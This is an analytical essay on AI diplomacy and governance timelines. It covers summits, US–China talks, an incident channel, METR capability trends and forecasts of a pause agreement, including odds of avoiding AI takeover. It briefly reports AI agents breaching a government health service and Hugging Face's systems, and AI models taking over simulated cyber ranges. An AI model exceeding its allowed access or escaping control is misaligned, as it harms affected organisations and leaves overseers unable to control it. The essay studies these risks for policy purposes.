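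According to the Alignment Forum post, intelligence agencies' past estimates of hidden assets such as tanks and warheads had a median error of about 15%. The writer expects compute to be easier to count than missiles, but doubts that anyone could be sure of noticing if China hid 5% of its compute. As China made more of its own chips, verification would depend more on Chinese companies' sales records, which the United States would be less able to check.

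A small share can still be a lot of hardware. The AI Futures Project's median estimate for a secret Chinese project, before allowing for detection, was the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. That many H100s would draw about two gigawatts, though newer chips with the same computing power would need less. They would be conspicuous in one place, but if they were split among sites of 1,000 H100s, each site would use about 1.4 megawatts, no more than many ordinary factories. Linking such sites for a single training run would be harder than using one big data center, but Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to do it with little loss.

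Alexander reports that a project with 1.5% of the compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, so Plan A aims to finish its work within about that time. Better algorithms could shorten the period. The estimate of what a country could hide also assumes only one year of preparation. Several years of public negotiations would give a government more warning, much as the delay before the allied export controls gave Chinese companies time to stock up.

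## AI diplomacy since 2023 beside AI progress

Between November 2023 and December 2026, governments held four AI summits, opened one AI treaty for signature and set up a scientific panel at the United Nations. The United States and China also agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. None of these agreements sets a common limit on how powerful an AI system may be, so inspectors would have no such limit to check yet, even if their equipment were ready. Over the same period, the length of software tasks that AI could complete in about half of attempts grew from several minutes to more than a working day, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person.

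| Agreement | Proposal | Start of talks | Agreed or signed | Took effect | First report or other check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House company commitments | May 2023 | May 2023 | July 2023 | At once | None |
| Bletchley Declaration | June 2023 | Mid-2023 | November 2023 | At once | None |
| Council of Europe convention | September 2019 | April 2022 | September 2024 | May 2026 at the earliest | Within two years of joining |
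| UN scientific panel | September 2024 | Early 2025 | August 2025 | February 2026 (members appointed) | Yearly reports by the panel |
| First US–China AI talks | November 2023 | May 2024 | None | None | None |
| US–China incident channel | September 2026 | September 2026 | September 2026 | No date announced | None |

The dates before 2026, and those of the UN panel, are the ones that official accounts usually give.

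### The summits

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced in June 2023 that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. Five months later, at Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to work together to understand the risks, but the declaration doesn't require any government to take any specific action. Its most lasting product is probably an international scientific report on AI safety, led by Yoshua Bengio, which first appeared in full in January 2025.

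The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closest to setting a limit, although companies rather than governments made the promises. Sixteen companies, including one from China, agreed to decide what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. Each company chose its own level, and nobody else had to approve it. The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their plans, and most did.

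About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement in Paris on making AI open and inclusive, but the United States and Britain refused. A year later in New Delhi, more than 80 countries, including both the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that was mostly about sharing AI's benefits. The number of signatories grew while the summits gave less attention to AI's dangers. This change partly reflects the hosts' priorities, but a statement about benefits is also easier to sign.

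Two efforts in November 2026 brought safety back into AI diplomacy. France launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories included six countries and ten companies, among them Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

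On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His appeal isn't binding. A year would be quick by the UN's standards. Negotiators took 15 months to finish the text of the climate convention, even though it set no firm limits on emissions.

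### Promises by companies

Companies have often reached agreements faster than governments, mainly because fewer people have to agree. In May 2023 the White House invited the heads of four AI companies to discuss safety. Eleven weeks later, seven companies promised to test their models before release, protect them from theft and share information about risks. The promises were voluntary, and the White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept them.

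The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary, but it now has some deadlines. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, to mean all AI, so the accord covers more than artificial superintelligence (ASI). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

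If the companies meet that deadline, they will have outside auditors within three months of signing, which is quick compared with the treaties. Auditors could also notice things that a company would rather not report. But the companies are all American, they can leave the accord without breaking a treaty, and an audit of internal controls needn't limit what they train. The audits would also do little to reassure China unless Chinese officials could see the findings and trusted them.

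### The UN panel

The UN moved more slowly, towards an arrangement that requires even less of governments. In September 2024 its members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They took another 11 months to settle the terms. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

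The panel summarizes research once a year. It doesn't prescribe policies and has to leave out military AI. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither can require a government or company to do anything.

A panel might still save time in later negotiations. Negotiators finished the text of the comprehensive nuclear test ban fairly quickly, partly because scientists had spent decades working out how to detect tests. But the panel does not cover military AI, a subject on which rivals would most need a shared account of the facts.

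### The Council of Europe's convention

The only treaty on AI in general comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union. It began studying the idea in September 2019, and its negotiating committee first met in April 2022. Ministers adopted the text in May 2024, and the convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September. The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union were among the first to sign. The process took two years and five months from the first negotiating meeting to signature, or five years including the study.

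The convention requires its parties to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This requirement applies fully to public authorities. For private companies, each country may either apply the convention's rules directly or take other suitable measures. Countries must also assess whether they need to ban or suspend particular uses of AI, but they may decide that they don't.

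The convention would do little about a takeoff. It doesn't cover national defense, countries don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it exempts most research and development. China didn't take part in the negotiations.

The convention takes effect a little over three months after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It did not have these by the start of 2026, so it couldn't take effect before May 2026, 20 months after it opened for signature. Five ratifications is a low threshold and the convention imposes few burdensome duties, so the delay looks more like a lack of urgency than opposition.

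The European Union has imposed stricter duties through its own legislation rather than a treaty. Its AI Act requires developers, wherever they are based, to assess serious risks and report serious incidents if they offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU. The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, and those duties began more than four years later, in August 2025. The original proposal had no rules for such models, and lawmakers added them partway through the process, largely after ChatGPT appeared. Any slow negotiation about AI is likely to face the same problem of the technology changing before the rules are finished.

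### Washington and Beijing

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold them, and lasted one day. The delegations described their concerns, published no joint statement and never held a second round. In Lima that November, the two presidents agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting but set up no way to verify it.

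The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected a protocol of best practices to keep private groups with bad intentions from exploiting the strongest models. By September, the main American proposal was for each country to notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, which Bessent suggested to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, he presented this as a way to communicate, not as anything like a treaty. The American side kept chip export controls out of the talks, although China has consistently wanted to reopen that issue.

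China's commerce ministry called the New York talks the first AI dialogue under the US-China trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). The previous formal AI dialogue, in Geneva, was 28 months earlier.

Xi arrived in Washington three days after Bessent made his proposal. On 25 September, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. That evening the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for incidents. China confirmed both the next day. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, and that the one-page Chinese statement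 gave few details.

Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails while his officials discussed them with China, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman welcomes further talks but wants the UN to remain the main channel for governing AI.

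The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for an hour. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same sentence, he also ruled out autonomy for "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. The second wording is narrower. A rule for all military decisions would cover a drone choosing a target, while a rule for major actions might cover only the order to begin an attack.

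China's account of the meeting doesn't settle which he meant. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it mentions no agreement about military decisions. The presidents may well have agreed in conversation, but the evidence is weaker than for the nuclear promise in Lima, which both governments wrote down. Neither promise comes with inspections, and it is hard to see how an inspector could confirm that a person had made a decision inside another country's military command.

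### Whether the incident channel works

Neither government appears to have announced that the channel is operating. The White House wrote in September that the two countries had "agreed to establish" it, and China's State Council used almost the same words, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent still described an agreement to set up a direct channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xinhua's report on Shenzhen doesn't mention the channel.

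The status of the dialogue is only slightly clearer. The White House promised another exchange "by November", and China promised one in November. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release. Xinhua's report doesn't mention a session on testing either.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not name any staff for the channel, define a reportable incident or explain what a government should do after receiving a warning. Treasury and trade officials have led the US side of the talks with China's trade negotiators. They may not run the channel, and they are unlikely to be the first to hear that an AI agent has escaped.

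American and Chinese officials could easily disagree about what meets Bessent's threshold of a national security event. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, though OpenAI reported no evidence that it had reached any individual patient's records. In July agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. American officials might not have reported either incident to China. If the same thing happened to a Chinese ministry, officials there might mistake it for an American attack. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns of this kind of misreading in an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to notify each other.

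Any such channel also depends on a company telling its own government, because Washington can't use a direct line to warn Beijing about an incident it hasn't been told about. Even the government of Australia, an American ally, didn't learn of the June breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The 1963 hotline was working ten weeks after the United States and the Soviet Union signed their memorandum. Ten weeks after the Washington announcement was 4 December 2026. The AI channel needs much less new equipment than the hotline did, so most of the remaining work is probably deciding who will answer it and what counts as a reason to use it.

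### What AI gained in the meantime

METR tracks AI progress by *time horizon*, the length of coding task that a model completes in half of its attempts. It has measured models going back to 2019, so readers can see roughly how capable AI was when each negotiation began and ended.

| Interval | Length | Best time horizon at the start | Best time horizon at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe talks to signature, April 2022 to September 2024 | 29 months | Under 1 minute | About 20 minutes |
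| First to fourth AI summit, November 2023 to February 2026 | 27 months | Under 10 minutes | Roughly 12 to 15 hours |
| UN promise of a panel to its appointment, September 2024 to February 2026 | 17 months | About 20 minutes | Roughly 12 to 15 hours |
| First US–China AI dialogue to the next, May 2024 to September 2026 | 28 months | About 10 minutes | Too long for these tests to measure well |

Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the horizon doubled about every four months. If that pace continues, the horizon will multiply by 2^(t/4) during a negotiation lasting t months. It would grow eightfold during a one-year negotiation and about 150-fold during one as long as the Council of Europe's. It grew considerably less during the actual Council of Europe talks because progress was slower in 2022 and 2023.

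The February 2026 figure is uncertain. METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models, and its results were compatible with a horizon anywhere from about 5 hours to more than 60. A model that succeeds half the time may also be too unreliable for much ordinary work. But even 5 hours is about 30 times the horizon at the time of the Bletchley summit.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how well AI agents can break into simulated company networks. One of its simulated attacks has 32 steps. A leading model from 2024 completed fewer than two of them on average, and one from February 2026 completed nearly ten. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute gave Mythos Preview more computation, which accounts for some of the difference, but an attacker could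 also buy more computation.

That network was small and weakly defended. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. Nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended, so a real company might be harder to attack. Still, AI beat the hardest network less than eight months after first beating the easier one. During those months, the United States and China, which had no regular AI talks at the start, agreed on a channel but haven't published what triggers it.

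### Falling behind, or fast when leaders care

Diplomacy appears to be falling behind AI progress. After three years of summits, neither the United States nor China has accepted an international limit on training or an inspection of its data centers. The United States signed the summit declaration at Bletchley, refused to sign the one in Paris, signed the one in New Delhi, and voted against the UN's panel. Its dialogue with China lapsed for more than two years. Meanwhile, the best models became much better at hacking, one of the dangers governments had named at Bletchley.

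But governments have acted quickly when their leaders wanted something. Sunak got both the US and China to sign a declaration within five months of announcing a summit. The US–China incident channel was agreed less than a week after it was proposed, and about four months after the Beijing summit. The agreement came about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, faster than the hotline followed the Cuban missile crisis or the conventions followed Chernobyl. However, the hotline agreement and the conventions included working details. The US and China had also been discussing AI since May, so the break-in doesn't fully explain their agreement.

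Like the hotline, the September agreement was probably quick because neither side gave up anything valuable. Its speed is therefore weak evidence about how long a limit on training would take to negotiate. Neither government appears to have publicly proposed such a limit to the other, so nobody knows whether talks would last months or fail. The two governments could probably have set up an incident channel much earlier. They discussed AI risks in May 2024 and needed no new technology to exchange warnings, yet they didn't agree to do so until September 2026.

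Declarations and capability scores have no common scale. A model with twice the time horizon isn't necessarily twice as dangerous, and four summits aren't equivalent to some fraction of a treaty. Diplomacy can also catch up in a single step. Two governments could agree to stop large training runs without first negotiating all the agreements they had missed, and the limit would apply to the latest models as well as older ones. Delay still makes a limit harder to enforce, because better algorithms let smaller data centers produce the same capabilities, and possibly harder to negotiate, because the country in the lead may expect to gain more by continuing.

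The new dialogue also depends on relations that have little to do with AI. It began inside trade talks, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). George Chen, a consultant Ng interviewed in Shenzhen, thinks that farm trade is much easier to advance than AI or chips, and that both governments may prefer to start with easy subjects to build trust. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

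## Forecasts and scenarios of an AI agreement

The US and China have not held talks on a training limit, but a few people have estimated how long such talks would take or written scenarios of how they might go. In a 2023 study, Oliver Guest estimated that it would take about four years to get from widespread alarm about AI to a signed US–China agreement. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the two countries stop training new models within a year of agreeing to cooperate.

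### Four years from alarm to signature

Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, made the first direct estimate. It was for an agreement forbidding training runs that seemed likely to produce powerful AI with aims its makers didn't intend. The two countries would keep AI chips away from countries that stayed out, and would check on each other through inspections and records kept by the chips.

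The estimate starts from what Guest calls a risk awareness moment, after which people worry enough about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. The worry could build gradually, without any single accident to set it off. Guest thought an agreement would require such a moment among policy elites, and probably the public too, in at least one of the two countries. A worried government could then offer the other government something in return for joining.

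Guest estimated how long the negotiations would last by weighting the average durations of five classes of past agreement.

| Class of past agreement | Average time | Weight | Adds to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic arms agreements between Washington and Moscow | 3.4 years | 10% | 0.3 years |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 3.9 years | 20% | 0.8 years |
| Safeguards agreements between richer countries and the IAEA | 9.4 years | 20% | 1.9 years |
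| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 2.9 years | 20% | 0.6 years |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 3.2 years | 30% | 1.0 years |
| Weighted average | | | About 4.5 years |

The safeguards agreements have a fifth of the weight but account for about two-fifths of the average, which would be about 3.3 years without them. Guest also timed them differently, from the date a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the date its safeguards agreement took effect, whereas the arms-control and multilateral figures stop at signature. These countries were in no great hurry, either. There is still a case for including the safeguards agreements, because the negotiations were about inspections, which would probably be the hardest part of an AI agreement too.

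The other classes have weaknesses too. The last class in the table is a subset of the one above it, so a single dataset, compiled by Simonelli, gets half the weight. The averages also leave out talks that never produced an agreement.

Guest then lowered the estimate to four years, mainly because frightened leaders would hurry. The reduction is small partly because leaders might also go slowly on purpose while they learned which safety measures worked. Guest's 90% interval is two to eight years, and Guest pictured the distribution as roughly lognormal, so taking half as long as expected is about as likely as taking twice as long. This distribution gives about a 25% chance of a signature within three years and well under a 1% chance within one year.

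These figures apply only if the governments negotiate seriously. Guest put the chance of that at about 40%, assuming that policy elites and the public in both countries were alarmed and that people worried about AI pushed hard for an agreement. To get this estimate, Guest multiplied a 60% chance that the United States and some allies would informally agree on what they wanted by a 70% chance that serious talks with China would follow. Combining the 40% with the curve gives about a 10% chance of a signed agreement within three years of the alarm.

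Guest estimated a 70% chance that, within six months of signature, the agreement would be in force or countries would mostly be following it informally. Guest thought two more months of work might move this figure to anywhere between 40% and 80%. The estimate assumes that negotiators would work out verification during the talks, and Guest hadn't looked at how long verification systems usually take to set up. Four years of talks would probably be enough time to develop the verification equipment, but only if engineers started well before signature.

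In a follow-up post, another researcher, at the Bristol AI Safety Centre, tried to work out whether an agreement could come in time. The researcher first guessed that negotiations would take one to two years after a risk awareness moment, perhaps with an agreement in principle first and the details later. But the researcher then used Guest's estimate of four years, because Guest had studied the question more thoroughly. The post concluded that there was at least a 40% chance of having enough time. Because that conclusion relies on Guest's estimate, it isn't independent support for it. The one-to-two-year guess is more independent but less researched.

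It is also hard to tell when the four years begin. The post gave a 44% chance that American policy elites were already having a risk awareness moment, and a slightly better than even chance that Chinese elites were. If both groups were having one in 2023, Guest's central estimate would put the signing of an agreement in about 2027. Talks on a training limit haven't started.

Guest's study is careful, but it is one person's judgment, made before governments had held any AI summits. Diplomacy in 2026 gives only mixed reasons to revise it. The Next Web reported that Trump and Xi signed no AI framework in Beijing in May, but the incident channel they agreed on in September suggests that the two governments can start talking about AI without a catastrophe prompting them.

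Metaculus, a website where people make and score predictions, has a broader forecast. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) covers any treaty that controls or monitors AI development. In July 2025, forecasters gave a 19% chance of one by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040. A treaty that only monitored AI would count, so the chance of one that limits AI should be lower. The figures also predate the 2026 talks.

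### A pause within a year

The AI Futures Project published Plan A on 9 July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. Plan A's lead author, Thomas Larsen, told Axios that superintelligence should arrive over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", instead of in one year (*First look*, 2026). *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarizes the scenario's timetable.

| Year in the scenario | The agreement | AI development |
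|---|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States proposes a deal and China accepts. Companies declare their chips, each side sends inspectors, and most other countries join by the end of the year | New training runs stop. Existing models keep running |
| 2030 | Governments settle on lasting principles | Research resumes, almost all of it in public |
| 2034 | Each side can destroy the other's newer data centers if the deal fails | AI keeps improving under agreed limits |
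| 2035 | Governments agree to stop at this level | AI matches the top human experts in every field, then pauses |
| 2040 | Regulators gradually loosen the rules | AI moves carefully towards superintelligence |

Verification is meant to be crude in the first year. Companies that have bought more than the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips declare them first. Within a year, inspectors have accounted for every company with more than about 2,800 H100 equivalents. Meanwhile, each country installs devices in the other's data centers to confirm that nobody is training a new model. By December, each is confident that the other isn't hiding more than about 1% of its AI compute.

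*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* puts the long negotiation after the pause, which saves a lot of time. Governments would usually negotiate the permanent rules first and then carry them out. A government is more likely to accept a rough deal if it expects to replace it soon. The risk is that the temporary pause ends before governments have agreed on what should follow, as the informal halt to nuclear testing did in 1961.

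Even so, one year is very fast. New START took two years from first talks to first inspection, even though negotiators had an earlier treaty to work from. Syria moved much faster, but it was a weak country threatened with American bombing. In Plan A, two rivals of similar strength inspect each other's most valuable industry, using equipment that would take one or two years to develop. The timetable would be more believable if engineers had finished that equipment before 2029.

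The scenario's start date may also be too late. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, reports that he thinks there is about an even chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. If it is, the deal would come after the takeoff had begun.

### The authors' odds

Plan A doesn't expect governments to follow it. It compares its plan with several other things the United States might do, and five of its authors estimated how likely each was. Lifland also estimated, for each plan, how likely people would be to avoid an AI takeover and how long takeoff would last, measured here from the Automated Coder to an AI capable of taking over. Hamamoto lists the results.

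| What the United States does | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a verified deal with China (Plan A) | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| Sabotages China's AI program to gain time | About 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| Regulates its own companies | About 1½ years | 45% | 8–25% |
| Leaves the leading company to slow down by itself | About 1 year | 40% | 10–20% |
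| Races | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland says he is not at all confident in the exact figures, only that Plan A is much better than the four alternatives in the table. Some of the others disagree with him about particular plans. For instance, Greenblatt gives a 55% chance of avoiding a takeover in a race, while Kokotajlo gives 10%. But all five consider racing the most likely outcome.

The interview summary gives a higher range for Plan A, 5–20%, perhaps because that range includes anything similar to the plan. Both ranges fit Greenblatt's remark, in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, that Plan A "isn't likely to happen" but is still worth pushing for. Greenblatt thinks verification and openness would help even if governments carried out the rest badly.

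The deal would also have to last. Friedman cites the authors' own estimate that it has a roughly 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Lifland has put the risk at 35–40% in the first five years. If the deal has a 3–15% chance of happening and then a 52% chance of lasting ten years in good condition, the chance of both is about 2–8%.

The scenario can be useful despite these low odds. Writing a scenario means specifying who does what and when, which can reveal steps that don't fit together. But it can't show that the steps are likely, because the writers decide how each government behaves. A plan that needs five separate things to go right, each with an 80% chance, works only about a third of the time. Plan A's timetable is therefore better evidence about which steps would have to come first than about how long real negotiations would take.

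### Whether Plan A assumes what it needs

Friedman mainly objects that Plan A assumes the political change on which everything else in it depends. The United States and China might both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead. Plan A would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, so China might accept it but Washington might not. China might reject a deal that preserved the American lead.

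Friedman also thinks Plan A assumes each government has the other's strengths. An American president would have to direct private companies as quickly as a Chinese leader can, despite Congress, the courts and the states. China would have to accept independent audits and disclose work connected to its military. An election victory or a frightening accident wouldn't give either government those abilities.

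Alexander acknowledges in *Introducing Plan A* that the United States behaves wisely because the story requires it to, but other countries are supposed to act as they really would. In the scenario, China agrees because it shares many of America's worries and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay by another critic, doubts that China will see things this way. The essay puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in batteries, robots, electricity and much else. Chinese leaders may expect to catch up, or may not believe that an eight-month lead could be decisive. They might then reject one of the most intrusive agreements in history because they don't expect the defeat it would help them avoid.

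One of Plan A's authors replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, since the side falling behind usually does. That is plausible, but both sides have to want an agreement at the same time, and the side that is ahead may prefer to wait, as Dulles did in 1955. An agreement would be more likely if neither government knew who would win, or if both were more afraid of losing control of AI than of losing to each other.

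Mowshowitz, who recommends reading the scenario but doesn't endorse the plan, replies more generally that governments ordered lockdowns and handed out trillions of dollars in 2020, which almost nobody would have thought politically possible that January. This is a fair reason not to call anything impossible, but most of those measures were domestic, and the main treaty to come out of the pandemic is still unfinished.

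### Who would decide later questions

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a further objection that matters more for timing, which is that Plan A has detailed rules for tracking chips but almost none for settling disagreements about what companies may do with them. In the scenario, such a disagreement arises in 2031, when a Chinese company discovers a way for AI to learn on the job. American regulators think it is too dangerous and Chinese ones don't. The two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to ban the method if the United States does too.

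The critic argues that an agreement is supposed to replace this kind of contest with a procedure. Without a procedure, each government would give its rival the power to cripple its economy before knowing how they would settle a dispute. That could make both governments slower to sign.

The Plan A author replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. The author thought even a loose arrangement would be better than an unregulated race. Kokotajlo has also compared the cooperation he wants to the wartime alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, in which officials stayed in constant contact instead of relying on a single signed set of rules.

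Leaving procedures out would probably shorten the first negotiation, as postponing the annex let governments adopt the Pandemic Agreement. But it would move the bargaining into the years when AI was improving quickly, and every new technique might need its own deal. The wartime alliance also had a common enemy and a clear goal, and didn't last long after achieving it. The first agreement could at least keep any disputed training method banned until both countries approve it. That rule would be simple, but either country could use it to block the other's best ideas.

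### If the deal breaks down

Under Plan A, governments would keep building data centers during the slowdown. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if the deal failed, companies would restart the race with far more compute than they had when they stopped, so the takeoff could be much faster than if there had never been an agreement.

Plan A would place new data centers where they wouldn't survive a breakdown of the agreement. China would build its new ones in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so that each country could destroy the other's. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that building more compute is good under a coordinated slowdown, provided that governments prepare for a breakdown.

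This arrangement would take time to set up, and the two countries would have to persuade Canada and Mongolia to take part. Friedman adds that someone might be tempted to seize or destroy vulnerable data centers during a false alarm. A missile launch is also fairly easy to recognize, whereas experts might disagree about whether the other side had started a dangerous training run. An agreement that restricted the growth of compute would avoid much of the problem but give up some of the benefits that are supposed to make Plan A attractive.

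### Starting with one country

The authors have since become more interested in an approach that could start without China. Hamamoto notes that in August 2026 they suggested the United States might regulate its own companies first and then try to extend the rules abroad. Their options include a temporary pause and a rule that companies may automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Kokotajlo proposed cutting the share of compute that leading companies spend on AI research from about half to roughly 10%.

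Kokotajlo argues that American rules would slow China as well, because Chinese companies learn much from American models. Congress would still have to act. Lifland estimates that domestic regulation alone would lengthen takeoff by only about half a year compared with racing, but that time could be valuable if the two governments used it to negotiate. American rules that were already working would also give China a specific example to match.

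### What a full halt would require

Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at MIRI (2025) drafted a much stricter deal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think superintelligence built with current methods would probably be disastrous. Their agreement would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers knew how to make it safe, which they say could take decades.

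The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ban would be severe, since training DeepSeek's R1 took about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models.

Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about five years to reach the upper limit but only 18 days to pass the lower one. Someone with a small cluster could therefore still break the rules on approval, but probably couldn't train a very large model in secret. Better algorithms would make the chip limit less effective, so the draft also bans research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to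 verify.

Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach to research and proposes that companies publish almost all of it. Its authors expect openness to expose dangerous work and help safety researchers. A commenter on their announcement objected that somebody might publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on ordinary hardware. One author replied that restricting what researchers can say would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to restrictions if they had enough political support.

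Scher and colleagues would phase in their agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on an executive council, which could later admit other powerful countries. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, intelligence and inspections. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips. Once engineers had developed controls built into the chips, these could replace some of that access, so the agreement could start before the best technology was ready.

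The council also makes the draft's process for later decisions clearer than Plan A's. Governments could change the training thresholds after the agreement took effect, and the small number of decision-makers is meant to make that quick. But the council would start with only two members, so it could deadlock whenever they disagreed.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, it would take perhaps a couple of years for someone else to catch up. If these estimates are right, the two countries could begin without a worldwide treaty, but they would have only about two years to bring in or hold back everyone else.

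The draft has no dates and acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet. It is meant to give governments a text they can use if that changes. Like the drafts available after Chernobyl, it could save weeks or months of legal and technical work, but would save much less time if the United States and China still disagreed about whether to stop AI development at all.

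## Which agreements fit within which takeoff

An agreement that takes four years can still come in time if governments start early or the takeoff is long. It helps if

head start + window > negotiation + delay.

The head start is the time from the start of serious talks to the Automated Coder. The window is the time from the Automated Coder to the point of no return. Negotiation lasts until governments agree, and the delay lasts from then until they change what they do, which may happen before or after the agreement becomes law.

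New START took about a year to negotiate and ten more months to enter into force. If two governments began talks on the day a company got an Automated Coder and moved at that pace, the window would have to last more than 21 months. If they had begun a year earlier, just over nine months would be enough. Starting talks a year earlier therefore helps as much as lengthening the takeoff by a year, and it doesn't require any company to slow down.

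The head start can also be negative, since governments that open talks six months into a takeoff have lost six months of the window. The United States and China haven't opened talks on a training limit, so they aren't building a head start yet.

### A worked example

The calculation below combines Guest's estimate of how long an agreement would take with Lifland's odds on how long a takeoff would last. It is an illustration, not a published forecast.

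Guest's estimate has a median of four years and a 90% interval of two to eight. If it follows a lognormal distribution, the chance of a signature within t years is

F(t) = Φ(ln(t/4) / 0.42),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 0.42 is ln 2 divided by 1.645. This gives about 0.05% within one year, 5% within two and 25% within three. Guest counted from the moment of alarm instead of the first session, but expected only months between them, so the calculation treats the two as the same.

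In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, Lifland gave a 30% chance of a takeoff lasting under one year, 30% of one to three years and 40% of more than three years. These takeoff lengths are measured up to superintelligence, so we assume for now that the point of no return comes at the same time. We also assume that the speed of the talks is independent of the speed of the takeoff.

If serious talks begin at the Automated Coder, the total chance of a signature ranges from about 10% to about 47%, because a takeoff could fall anywhere within its band. The low end applies if every takeoff is as short as its band allows, since only the slow ones then leave a real chance of a signature (0.4 × 25%). The high end applies if every takeoff is as long as its band allows (0.3 × 0.05% + 0.3 × 25% + 0.4 × 100%).

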